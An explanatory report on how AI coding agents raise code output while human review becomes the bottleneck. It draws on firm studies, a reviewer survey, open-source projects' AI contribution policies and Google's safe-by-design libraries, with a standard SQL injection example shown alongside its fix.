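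Many press reports in October described an older version of the paper, which had data only up to March 2026 and lower figures. In that version, pull requests had risen by 23%, and the time from submission to merge by 49%, or from 7.03 to 10.48 days according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes had nearly doubled, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). Most headlines led with the finding that there was no statistically significant increase in the work firms completed. The November version revises that finding to a 13.7% rise in tasks completed in Jira, a widely used tool for tracking work, though Chen and Stratton call the result borderline. Newer data, a different set of firms or a change of method could each explain the difference.

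### From written code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers the whole path from a line of code to a published release. The 27 May version follows more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub activity and internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Press coverage in October reported more than 500,000 developers and the same general pattern.

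Comparing people who use AI with people who don't has become difficult, because many apparent non-users have an AI tool that nobody can see. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a developer from exactly one year earlier, when such tools were rarer. The two had to have been similarly active in the preceding 12 weeks. The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task away and return with a finished change. For a developer who had adopted all three, output at each stage rose by these multiples:

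| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to "human bottlenecks", including review. They have good evidence of a bottleneck somewhere, but most of the shrinkage comes too early for a colleague's review to explain it. The multiple falls by a factor of seven between lines and pull requests, and by a factor of about two between pull requests and releases. Much of the agents' code never reached a pull request, perhaps because the developer discarded it, or it arrived in much longer pull requests than before. The second drop could also reflect fixed release schedules, since a project that publishes a release every month can put twice as many changes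 into each one without publishing more often.

To describe how AI and people combine, Demirer and colleagues use a production function, a formula that gives output for any amount of two inputs. Here the inputs are what the AI produces, A, and the human effort at the next stage, H. Finished work, F, is

F = (w × A^ρ + (1 − w) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w measures how much each input matters at the starting point. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 1 or more, enough AI output can make up for any shortage of human effort. If σ is 0, the scarcer input limits output, as with left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

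Suppose that the weights are equal, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, and that A and H both start at 1, so that F is also 1. If AI output rises to ten times its old level and human effort stays where it was, then

F = (½ × 10^(−3) + ½ × 1^(−3))^(−1/3) = (0.5005)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Ten times the AI output gives about 26% more finished work. The table gives a few other cases.

| AI output | Human effort | Finished work |
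|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling AI output achieves most of the gain possible from more code, and further increases make almost no difference. Increasing human effort by 50%, however, raises finished work from 1.26 to 1.89. If this formula describes a company at all well, its managers should care much more about the supply of reviewers than about the speed of its agents.

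The 26% figure depends heavily on the weights. With a weight of one quarter on AI output, the tenfold increase gives 10% more finished work, and with three quarters it gives 59%. Software also passes through several stages, each with its own human input in the model. If the 26% gain passes through a second stage with equal weights and no added effort, it shrinks to 10%. The actual results are better than that because agents now help at later stages too, and because people can move where they are needed, as they did at Chen and Stratton's 655 firms.

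Any problem with the measurements also affects the estimate of 0.25. If agents write five lines where a person would write one, or if releases simply get bigger, the data will show a large increase at the start and a small one at the end. The model will attribute that difference to a shortage of human effort. Reading other people's code is also only part of H, which covers everything people do at a stage, including deciding what to build and testing it.

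### Why did one company read less while others took longer?

At the company with the target, people commented on a smaller share of the code. At the 655 firms, reviewers wrote more comments per change and took longer to review it.

| | One company | 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times as many | 35.7% more |
| People on review | 1.5 times as many reviewers | 43.4% more review labour |
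| Human comments | On 21% of pull requests, down from 39% | 38.6% more per change |
| AI review | On 84% of pull requests | Tools at 79.1% of firms, but people still do most reviews |
| Sign of quality | Share of reverts flat or slightly down | Bug reports per developer flat |

The size of the increase probably explains much of the difference. The first company and the 655 firms both increased the people or hours they put into review by roughly half. That was enough at the 655 firms, where the number of pull requests rose by about a third, but far too little at the first company, where it tripled. The figures aren't quite comparable, since the factor of 3.1 is the first company's raw growth, including growth from new staff, while 35.7% is an estimate of what agents added at a typical firm. However, this is unlikely to account for such a wide gap. On this reading, companies keep reviewing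 properly for as long as they can find enough reviewers, and the 655 firms may end up like the first company if their output keeps growing.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues too found that AI-labelled pull requests took longer to review and drew more comments. If a company stops sending its easiest changes to human reviewers, its average review time can rise without any single review getting slower. For example, if 50 easy changes take an hour each to review and 50 hard ones take ten hours each, the average is 5.5 hours. If only the hard ones still go to a person, the average for human reviews rises 82% to ten hours, although people are reviewing half as many changes. Some of the 655 firms may have done this, but it can't fully explain the increase in average review time, because total review labour also rose.

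The mandate is a plausible cause of the change in review, because its target counted merged pull requests and thorough reviewing held down colleagues' counts. But everyone at the company had the same target, so there is no comparison group within it, and no study has looked at a similar company that tripled its output without such a target. He et al. found only a small change in output when the mandate was announced. Review might have responded more strongly, since approving a pull request quickly is easier than writing twice as much code.

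The company was also an unusually enthusiastic adopter of AI. It set no cap on what developers could spend on AI tools, and it had many recently created repositories. Towards the end of the study, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Most of the 655 firms also had AI review tools, so the difference was how far they let the tools replace human reviewers. The average across those firms may also hide quite a few that behaved like the first company. Publishing each firm's share of unreviewed pull requests would show how many.

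The timing of the two studies explains less of the difference in their results. Chen and Stratton's data run four months longer than He and colleagues', so if thin review had spread everywhere by the summer of 2026, Chen and Stratton's results should show some sign of it. But their estimates average over all the months since each firm adopted agents, so a recent change would show up only faintly.

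### Is review really the bottleneck?

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review is now the bottleneck in software, the step that limits how much gets finished. Longer waits alone don't show this. If every pull request takes ten days to merge instead of seven, after a few days' delay as many merge each week as are opened. Output falls behind only if the queue keeps growing, reviewers reject more of what they see, or reviewing takes up time people would otherwise have spent on other work.

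There is some evidence for the last two. In the October version of the paper, reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests, and labour moved from coding to review. In the November figures, completed tasks rose by 13.7% and pull requests by 35.7%, so there are now about 19% more pull requests per completed task. Rework after review could explain this, but so could smaller pull requests or work that nobody had entered in Jira. The tasks don't seem to have become larger or more complex, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which describes the October version.

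Some companies object that their code is held up after approval. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* quotes a recent report in which GitLab said that work now stalls at "compliance, security scanning, deployment, and incident response". GitLab has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools for testing, securing and deploying software. The objection also gets only partial support from GitLab's survey, in which 85% of 1,528 professionals agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to "reviewing and validating it", which could cover both human review and automated checks.

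The objection still applies to some companies. If a team releases its software every second Friday, a change approved on Wednesday reaches users no sooner than one approved on Thursday. Halving the review time would change almost nothing for such a team. He and colleagues can't say whether this applied to the company they studied, because they had no record of its releases. Demirer and colleagues counted releases but didn't measure how long approved changes had been waiting for one.

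They also found an obstacle after release. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has grown in Apple's and Google's app stores and in Chrome's extension store, but total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the three stores. Either many of the new applications aren't very good or users need time to find them, and faster review wouldn't help with either problem.

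In an interview with Chen and Stratton reported in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a senior engineer said that there is only ever one bottleneck at a time, and that it moves elsewhere when coding speeds up. A company can find its bottleneck by checking where work piles up. If pull requests are waiting for approval, it needs more or faster review, and if approved changes are waiting for a release, it needs to release more often.

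Where review is the bottleneck, removing it is worth a lot of money. In Chen and Stratton's five-year simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The exact figures deserve little trust because the technology changes every few months, but managers will notice the difference between them. Woodruff worries that a company's dashboard can show the same improvement whether the company makes review faster or does less of it.

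At the company with the target, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025, as the volume of code outgrew the reviewers. It fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests received a human comment, not because the reviewers had caught up. For pull requests that did receive one, the same measure had risen from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

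## What do reviewers and open-source maintainers now read, skip or refuse?

Company records show how long a pull request waited and whether anyone commented on it, but not what the reviewer looked at. Finding that out requires asking reviewers, as Newman and colleagues did.

The researchers held 24 interviews of 50 minutes each. Most of the interviewees worked in two very large repositories, where the researchers first contacted the people who had commented on the most pull requests. They then based a survey on the interviews and emailed it to 28,130 people, picked at random from those who had recently commented on code at the company. About 9% answered at least the opening questions, and 6% finished the survey. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the work as an intern there.

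Few of the results use all 2,590 responses. The survey had two branches, and people who remembered reviewing before AI saw only a random subset of the questions comparing reviewing then and now. Most of those comparisons come from about 240 to 320 people, and the one about keeping up comes from 825. With 300 respondents, chance alone could shift a percentage by up to six points. Who chose to respond is a bigger concern, because developers who are fed up with reviewing have more reason to fill in a survey about it.

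### What reviewers say has changed

The table gives respondents' main comparisons between now and the time before AI-assisted writing. Each row omits those who saw no change or took neither side.

| Statement | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted to higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| A change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% |
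| Keeping up with the volume and pace is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code looked right but was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 40% | 26% |
| A change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same mistakes appeared across many changes | 24% | 32% |
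| The author's reply or revision did not address my comments | 24% | 31% |
| The author did not respect my time | 22% | 31% |

The 71% could be a good or a bad sign. Some interviewees said that AI now clears away small mistakes, so they can think about the design. Others look at the design because they have no time to read the code line by line. On the orders page, either kind of reviewer would ask whether the staff want the order date or the dispatch date, but might not notice that the code drops the orders of 31 March. Unless another check has already caught that error, it reaches the customer service staff.

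The survey can't distinguish these cases, since a developer in either position would agree with the statement. But nearly half said they more often review less thoroughly than they want to, so lack of time is probably a large part of the reason. One interviewee, who felt under pressure to stay in full control, said "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

In a survey, 57% of respondents said they are now more selective about what they look at within a pull request. About 40% more often skim a change first to decide whether to read it in depth, wait or skip it, and a similar share more often sort their queue by importance or by where they can add the most. 38% more often hold back comments on minor issues. Only 34% spend more time on review, and 8% said they do none of the listed things more than before. One developer won't look at a change until its build errors are gone.

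Some faults, like a slower billing job, don't show in the changed lines. An interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view their mail 99% of the time. The team realised this only after the merge.

Of the respondents, 44% said authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. (The paper's running text gives 56% and 15%, which seem to belong to another question.) An agent can build a design in the time it takes to arrange a meeting about it, so some teams now review design and code together. This is convenient for authors, but if the design is wrong, the reviewer finds out from a finished pull request rather than a short conversation.

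Respondents also reported getting fewer of the informal benefits of review. Their exchanges with code authors feel less like mentoring, according to 62% of them, while 19% disagreed. One said "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs". Half said review is now less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. They split 43% to 38% on whether it still helps them understand the codebase, which is too close to show a change in either direction. More than half found reviewing more draining than before.

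The last three rows of the table show the opposite trend. They also contradict the interviews, in which people complained of blocking a bad change and getting a very similar one a month later. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees were unusual because they were senior, reviewed a lot and in some cases worked on old code that AI handles poorly. That seems right, and it means the study's most vivid complaints come from the people worst affected. Reviewers also said code authors take criticism less personally (31% to 12%), perhaps because neither side feels the code is really theirs.

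### Why the author's record has lost value

An author's record now tells a reviewer less about which changes to read closely. Suppose a senior developer's changes are faulty 5% of the time when she has thought them through, and a new colleague's 15%. In that case, the reviewer has good reason to spend most of the review time on the new colleague's changes.

Now suppose that both of them forward an agent's work unread half the time, and that these changes are faulty 20% of the time whoever sends them. The senior developer's overall fault rate rises to 12.5% and her colleague's to 17.5%. The ratio between them falls from 3 to 1.4, so a reviewer can infer much less about the risk from the author's name. The senior developer's average is also misleading, since half of her changes carry a 5% risk and the other half 20%. Knowing whether the author engaged with the code would now help the reviewer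 more than knowing who the author is.

Some leaders at the company therefore wanted authors to disclose their use of AI. One interviewee said that when he knows a person wrote the code, he checks the logic of every condition. Another said that when AI did the whole job, they also have to ask whether the change is the right one. Others said disclosure didn't help in practice, or couldn't say how much AI use makes a change "AI-authored". Reviewers also need to know whether the author studied the generated code or never opened it, and a label doesn't show this.

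### AI review and the workload

At the company, 93% of respondents had already reviewed pull requests that an AI review bot had commented on, and 82% had used AI in their own reviews. 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had worsened it. 68% said it had made them faster, while 11% said slower.

Yet Newman and colleagues found no sign that AI review made keeping up easier. None of their four measures of how much people used or encountered it was associated with less difficulty. People who used AI for their own reviews reported slightly more difficulty than people who didn't. The most likely reason is that developers with the longest queues are the ones who turn to AI. One interviewee built his review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews.

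Reviews can get faster while the weekly workload stays just as heavy. If AI cuts the time for each review by 20% while the number of reviews rises by 50%, the total time still rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Reviewers also have to read the AI's comments, and 89% said they check whether those comments are valid or relevant. Since only 18% had never used AI for review, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, the survey can't show how the same people would cope without it. The results do suggest that a company can't deal with its review queue just by buying an AI reviewer.

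### What reviewers think would help

Newman and colleagues asked which changes to working practice people had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most.

| Strategy | Used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents implicit knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
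| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready, for example by passing the build | 41% | 15% |
| Tools block changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

People could choose only among strategies they knew, which favours the common ones. Dividing the last column by the one before it roughly corrects for this. Among people who knew each strategy, about two-thirds put self-review in their top two, nearly three-quarters explained intent, and about half documentation. Training scores highest, at around four-fifths, but few people had tried it, and anyone who had tried only two strategies had little to choose from.

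Each of the three most popular strategies would have helped with the orders page. The developer might have spotted the missing day if she had read her agent's code before submitting it. With a sentence explaining that the list goes by order date, the reviewer would have known what to check with the staff. If someone had written down that the nightly billing job reads the same table, the developer and her agent could have taken it into account. One interviewee warned that such notes can backfire because agents treat old decisions as strict rules, which nobody meant them to be.

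All of this is opinion, and Newman and colleagues stress that people finding a strategy helpful doesn't show that it works. Reviewers also have an obvious reason to like strategies that give the work back to authors. Still, authors may be the only people with enough time for it, since someone who submits five changes a week has five to read, while her reviewer may have fifty.

### When the author is a stranger

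A manager at a company can tell programmers to read their own code before anyone else reviews it, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't give orders to the strangers who send them code. According to the AI policy of LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, maintainers often used to review anything a stranger sent, simply because sending it was a sign that the person might become a long-term contributor.

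Code that takes little effort to produce weakens that sign. LLVM's maintainers saw more and more "nuisance contributions" made with language models during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied LLVM's new rule. They had always received some nuisance contributions, but had managed without a formal policy until then.

Zig, a programming language, has one of the strictest policies. Its *Code of Conduct*, as it stood in July 2026, bans code and prose from language models, and also forbids contributors to use them for correcting spelling, translating, brainstorming or finding bugs. Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind Zig, explains the reasoning in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*. He compares dealing with contributors to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". He argues that a first pull request is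 rarely worth the trouble for its own sake, because a maintainer could often write the change in less time than it takes to coach the author. Zig coaches newcomers anyway, because some stay for years and their contributions are worth many times the effort.

Cro gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example helps in weighing the argument. Suppose that coaching a newcomer through a first pull request takes a maintainer two hours longer than writing the change herself, and that a newcomer who stays eventually saves the project 60 hours. If one in ten stays, the project saves an average of six hours per newcomer, more than the two extra hours spent coaching. If only one in fifty stays among people who rely on a model, the average saving is 1.2 hours, and the project loses time.

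Maintainers have to be even more selective when there are more newcomers than they can coach, as Cro says is now the case at Zig, because they then have to compare newcomers with one another. Even if people who use models brought in 3 hours each, maintainers would do better to spend their time on people who bring in 6. Cro can therefore accept that someone could contribute well with a model's help and still call it irrational to bet on such people while there are plenty of others.

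The main question is whether newcomers who use AI are a worse bet than those who don't, and Zig's evidence that they are is weak. Cro describes worthless pull requests that didn't compile, first submissions of 10,000 lines, and authors who denied using a model and then pasted its mistakes into the discussion. But Zig's team can only judge the AI-assisted work that it recognises. A newcomer who used a model carefully and understood the result would look like any other good newcomer, so the visible cases will make AI users look worse than they are. The ban adds to this effect, because careful people who follow rules will either stop using models or go elsewhere.

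### Accepting AI but holding a person responsible

LLVM accepts generated code as long as there is a "human in the loop". The policy was still under discussion on 13 January 2026, when Kleckner (2026) replied to comments on the draft in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. The September version requires contributors to read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to, label any substantial amount of it, and be able to answer questions about it. LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without a person's approval, including AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked.

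LLVM's central test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review, and it calls contributions that fail "extractive". A maintainer who thinks a pull request breaks the policy can paste in a standard reply asking the author to justify it, and can mark it so that other reviewers give it less priority. If nothing improves, moderators can lock the discussion. The maintainer doesn't have to prove that a model wrote the contribution, which is the hardest part of enforcing a ban on AI-generated code. But LLVM admits that the policy depends a good deal on the maintainer's judgement.

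LLVM shares Zig's concern for newcomers, but its rule to protect them is narrower. It reserves tasks labelled "good first issue" for people working without AI tools. These tasks are seldom urgent, and LLVM keeps them mainly so that people can learn by doing them. An agent could finish such a small fix in minutes, but the project would lose a chance to train a future maintainer.

Debian, which assembles a widely used operating system from thousands of other projects' programs, held a vote of its developers on AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. The ballot for the *General Resolution* (2026) had eight proposals, ranging from a ban written into the project's founding principles to general acceptance. Under the winning proposal, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", Debian neither endorses nor prohibits the tools. It expects contributors to understand, review and test what they submit, and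 encourages but doesn't require them to disclose AI help.

Debian (2026) counted 425 votes, from about 41% of its developers, who ranked the options. The winner, which left AI use to the individual, beat each of the others in a head-to-head count. It beat its closest rival, which asked contributors to disclose substantial AI help, by 203 votes to 148. The strictest ban needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above" but lost to it by 257 votes to 144. A milder proposal to keep AI output out of direct contributions beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192. Many developers could evidently have accepted that milder ban, but more preferred the winning option.

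Newman and colleagues list Debian among the organisations that require human review for all pull requests, but in its resolution Debian only asks contributors to review their own AI-assisted work. The resolution doesn't mention review by a second person, who might notice a requirement the contributor misunderstood.

### Closing the door to outsiders

Other projects filter contributions by who submits them. In January 2026, tldraw, which makes software for drawing on a shared canvas, announced that it would soon automatically close pull requests from outside contributors because too many were low-quality AI work. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) says dislike of AI did not motivate the decision. He writes code with AI tools himself, and the project already accepts such code.

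Several open-source projects have stopped or restricted public pull requests. Shigeoka's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (2026) reports that the browser project Ladybird stopped taking them on 5 June. It also lists tldraw and Codex, the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent, among the projects that have stopped or restricted them. The source is one developer's blog, so the details need checking against each project's own rules. The note-taking app Joplin is closing newcomers' pull requests without review, according to its notice *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*. The notice gives limited capacity as the reason and does not blame AI.

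This kind of rule is easy to enforce, because a program can check whether an account belongs to a known contributor. It guarantees that maintainers spend no time on strangers. But it excludes the newcomers whom Zig's ban is meant to protect, including those who write all their own code.

### curl and the reports it couldn't ignore

curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, was flooded mostly with reports of security flaws, which its team has to read as carefully as code. The team had paid for valid reports since 2019 through HackerOne, a platform for bug bounty programmes. It ended the payments on 31 January to reduce what it called "terror reporting", and moved the reports to GitHub (curl, 2026).

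After a month on GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and published a list of controls that GitHub didn't give maintainers. In GitHub's system for security reports, the team couldn't label junk reports, publish a rejected report marked as invalid, or block a reporter directly from the report, although GitHub offered labels and blocking for ordinary issues. GitHub also emailed the full text of each confidential report, and the team couldn't turn this off.

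*High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April post on the curl founder's blog, says that the junk reports had stopped. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all with AI help, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of junk. Ending curl's rewards may have driven some of the junk away, but it can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other projects told the founder that they saw the same trend. Better models probably explain much of the change.

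Good reports turned out to take more work than bad ones. The curl team can close a nonsensical report quickly, but for a real flaw it has to write a patch, assess the severity, find when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote later in 2026 that more than one report was arriving each day and that he spent almost all his time on them. In June, curl announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August so that the team could take a holiday.

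| Project | AI-assisted contributions | Outsiders | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zig | Refused | Welcome | July 2026 |
| LLVM | Accepted if a person has reviewed them and labels substantial use | Welcome, but no AI on beginners' tasks | September 2026 |
| Debian | Accepted, with voluntary disclosure | Same standards as everyone | August 2026 |
| tldraw | Accepted from its own team | Pull requests closed automatically | January 2026 |
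| curl | Accepted, and people decide every merge | Welcome, but no payment for reports | Mid-2026 |

### The case against bans

The usual objection to a ban is that nobody can enforce it, and curl's experience supports this. According to LWN, Stenberg required reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Banning offenders didn't help much either, because they could open a new account the next day. One losing proposal in Debian's vote called a ban counter-productive and unenforceable. Supporters of the strictest ban replied that it would be a statement of intent, which they trusted Debian's members to follow in good faith.

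That reply is reasonable for a community whose members know each other, but much weaker when contributors are strangers with throwaway accounts. Cro says that people who raise the problem of detection have missed the point. He doesn't explain why, but presumably a newcomer who relies on a model will reveal it once maintainers start asking questions, and one who never does has shown the understanding that Zig was looking for. If so, the ban works mainly as a warning, and maintainers still have to do the reading and questioning that reveals who understands the code.

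A ban also gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, which reviewers would like to know about. Zig refuses a contribution if the contributor says a model helped, so keeping quiet is the way to get a review. Disclosure has much milder consequences under LLVM's rules, so more people will presumably disclose. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the failure of curl's form suggests that people stop disclosing as soon as they expect it to count against them.

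Bans can turn away good work too, though clear examples are hard to find. Willison (2026) discusses an apparent case, a patch that would have let Zig's compiler do part of its analysis in parallel. A member of Zig's core team said they would have refused it even without the ban, because of what it would mean for the design of the language.

The loss is clearest with security flaws. Zig stays as it was if it ignores a stranger's new feature, but a project that ignores a report of a real vulnerability because a model found it leaves the flaw open to an attacker with the same model. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that refusing such reports would betray curl's users. A project could sensibly refuse generated code and still read generated bug reports, but Zig's rules exclude both.

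Refusing AI-assisted work doesn't solve the shortage of reviewers. Cro says that good pull requests to Zig have gone unreviewed for so long that valuable contributors may have lost interest.

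## What reading can a trusted framework or library spare the reviewer?

A team that can't find more reviewers can try to give its current reviewers less to read. The reviewer of the orders page, for example, read forty lines and never opened the framework or the date library, which together may contain many thousands.

The framework and the date library spare the reviewer reading in three ways. The library contains code, such as the rules for leap years, that her colleague would otherwise have written and she would have had to review. The framework checks who is logged in before it runs the code for any page, so no developer can forget that check. Every page also has the same structure, so she knows where to find the database query without reading everything else first.

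Familiar structure makes code faster to read but doesn't rule out errors. A coding agent's code can follow a framework's conventions perfectly and still fetch the wrong orders. Uniform formatting also makes reading faster. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) gives the example of a tool that formats all Go code in one standard style, which ended a whole class of review comments. Danjou's company sells software for merging pull requests, but this example is hard to dispute.

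### Why people trust libraries they haven't read

Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband*, published in April 2026, explains how engineers chose a library for a phone's modem. They needed code to read replies from DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. They picked hickory-proto, an open-source library, because it was very well maintained and widely used, with tests covering over 75% of its code. Once compiled, hickory-proto and the other libraries it relies on take up 350 kilobytes, while the code Google wrote to connect it to the modem takes up 4 kilobytes. Judging by compiled size, the engineers avoided writing and reviewing nearly ninety times as much code as they wrote for the connection.

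Using hickory-proto still took some work, because it brought in more than 30 dependencies and the engineers had to modify several of them to run on a modem. In tests, the modem then used more power and ran more slowly because the build had replaced the modem's own fast routines for copying and filling memory with general ones that came with the Rust programming language. A reviewer could have read either set of routines without seeing anything wrong.

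The usual grounds for trusting a library are long use, many users, named maintainers, a good set of tests and stable versions. Each makes it more likely that somebody has already found the faults, or will fix the next one. Garrett, in *The trust problem that you already solved*, calls this kind of trust "accumulated evidence", and a rough calculation shows how strong it can get. If a library has handled n inputs and nobody has seen a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this record satisfies

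(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a library has processed a million dates without a known failure, we can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about three in a million wrong. This assumes that somebody would have noticed a wrong date, that the library hasn't changed, and that future inputs will resemble past ones. The estimate is therefore less reliable for a new version, and it doesn't hold against an attacker who looks for inputs that nobody has tried.

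The xz backdoor shows how badly this evidence can fail. xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and its original maintainer had looked after it for more than a decade. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, he released two versions containing a hidden way into computers that accept remote logins. He disguised part of the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the release packages but not the public repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

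xz had a long history, a huge number of users and a named maintainer whom others had come to trust. These were good reasons to expect few accidental bugs in the old versions, but they said very little about what a maintainer might deliberately put into a new one.

### An invariant that every caller gets

Some libraries have a good record and also maintain an invariant, a property that stays true whatever the calling code does. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), by an engineer in Google's security group, describes how the company builds such invariants into the interfaces its developers use. One of its main examples is a database interface.

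Suppose the customer service staff also want to search the orders page by customer name. The developer's agent writes this, in Go:

```go
q := "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
rows, err := db.Query(q)
```

The code inserts `name`, the text the user typed, into a command written in SQL, the language used to query databases. This works for "Smith". But if someone types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the command ends with `WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every customer's orders. This is SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the database treats as part of the command.

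The standard remedy is to keep the command fixed and send the user's text separately, as a parameter:

```go
q := "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
rows, err := db.Query(q, name)
```

The database now looks for a customer whose name really is `x' OR 'a'='a`, and presumably finds nobody.

With an ordinary database interface, the program compiles in both cases, because `Query` accepts any string. A string doesn't record where it came from, so the reviewer has to trace its origin herself. If the query is in a helper function that takes some of its SQL from the caller, and sixty pages call that function, she has to check sixty places, and perhaps their callers too. A colleague can later make the query unsafe by changing a file that wasn't in the pull request she reviewed.

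Google's solution is a type, `TrustedSqlString`, which the database interface requires instead of an ordinary string. Developers can create one only through a small set of functions, which accept only text written in the program's source code or taken from another trusted source, such as a configuration file. A developer who tries to insert `name` into the command gets an error from the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, and has to pass `name` as a parameter instead.

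This works for every caller because the first piece of any query comes from a trusted source, and each step that extends the query adds another trusted piece. However many steps there are, the finished command contains nothing that a user typed. An expert has to check this short argument only once, for the few functions that build the type, and the compiler then checks every program that uses them.

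The reviewer of the search box no longer has to check where `name` came from. Instead, she looks for escape hatches, features that let a caller switch off the protection. Here, those are direct uses of the old database interface and functions that turn an ordinary string into a trusted one without checking it. She can look for them across the whole codebase with one search, whereas tracing sixty callers would cover only one helper function. She still has to check whether the query selects the right orders.

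### When the reviewer can rely on it

An invariant spares the reviewer this reading only if it covers all callers. If half the shop's pages still use the old interface, she first has to check whether the page she is reviewing is one of them. Google had this problem with older components, which it exempted from the new rules until somebody could rewrite them.

The compiler or another automated check also has to enforce the rule. Many libraries have rules that exist only in their documentation. For example, many encryption methods require that a number called a nonce never be used twice with the same key, because repeating it can expose the encrypted data. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) notes that general-purpose checking tools overlook requirements like this. If a library relies on its callers to handle nonces correctly, the reviewer still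 has to check that they do, however good the library's own code is.

Finally, escape hatches have to be few and easy to find. Google's build rejects risky operations by default, and a developer who needs one has to get the module onto a list that experts control. Kern says a simple text search before each merge can do the same job in a small repository. Either approach works only if the safe libraries cover nearly everything developers want to do. Otherwise, developers constantly ask for exceptions, which the experts then have to review.

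A reviewer who finds an escape hatch may also need to read the code around it. Rust prevents memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and lets developers bypass some of its rules only in blocks marked `unsafe`. But suppose an `unsafe` line relies on a list's stored length. If an ordinary line elsewhere in the same module set that length too high, the `unsafe` line would read memory that doesn't belong to the list. Kern therefore tells reviewers to examine the whole module.

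The experts can make mistakes too. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) studies Rust code that connects to libraries written in C and C++, which don't have Rust's protections. If such code has a soundness bug, a caller can follow all of Rust's rules and still cause a memory error. Searching the caller's code for `unsafe` would then find nothing, because the fault is in the library.

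Kern also assumes that developers mean well. A determined programmer could get around `TrustedSqlString` by storing every letter of the alphabet as trusted text and spelling out a user's input one letter at a time. Kern says this isn't a significant problem at Google because the code would be so obviously inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it.

### Google's results with injection flaws

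Google applied the same approach to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script in another user's browser. According to Kern's 2024 paper *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, the company used to find tens of these flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. By 2024, the yearly number across all applications built on the safe frameworks was in the low single digits. In 2025, Kern reported that hundreds of applications had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the past several years. Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the start, had never had one.

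Hundreds of applications using the safe database interfaces had gone more than a decade without a reported case of SQL injection. A small team of security engineers maintains both the libraries and the checks for thousands of developers.

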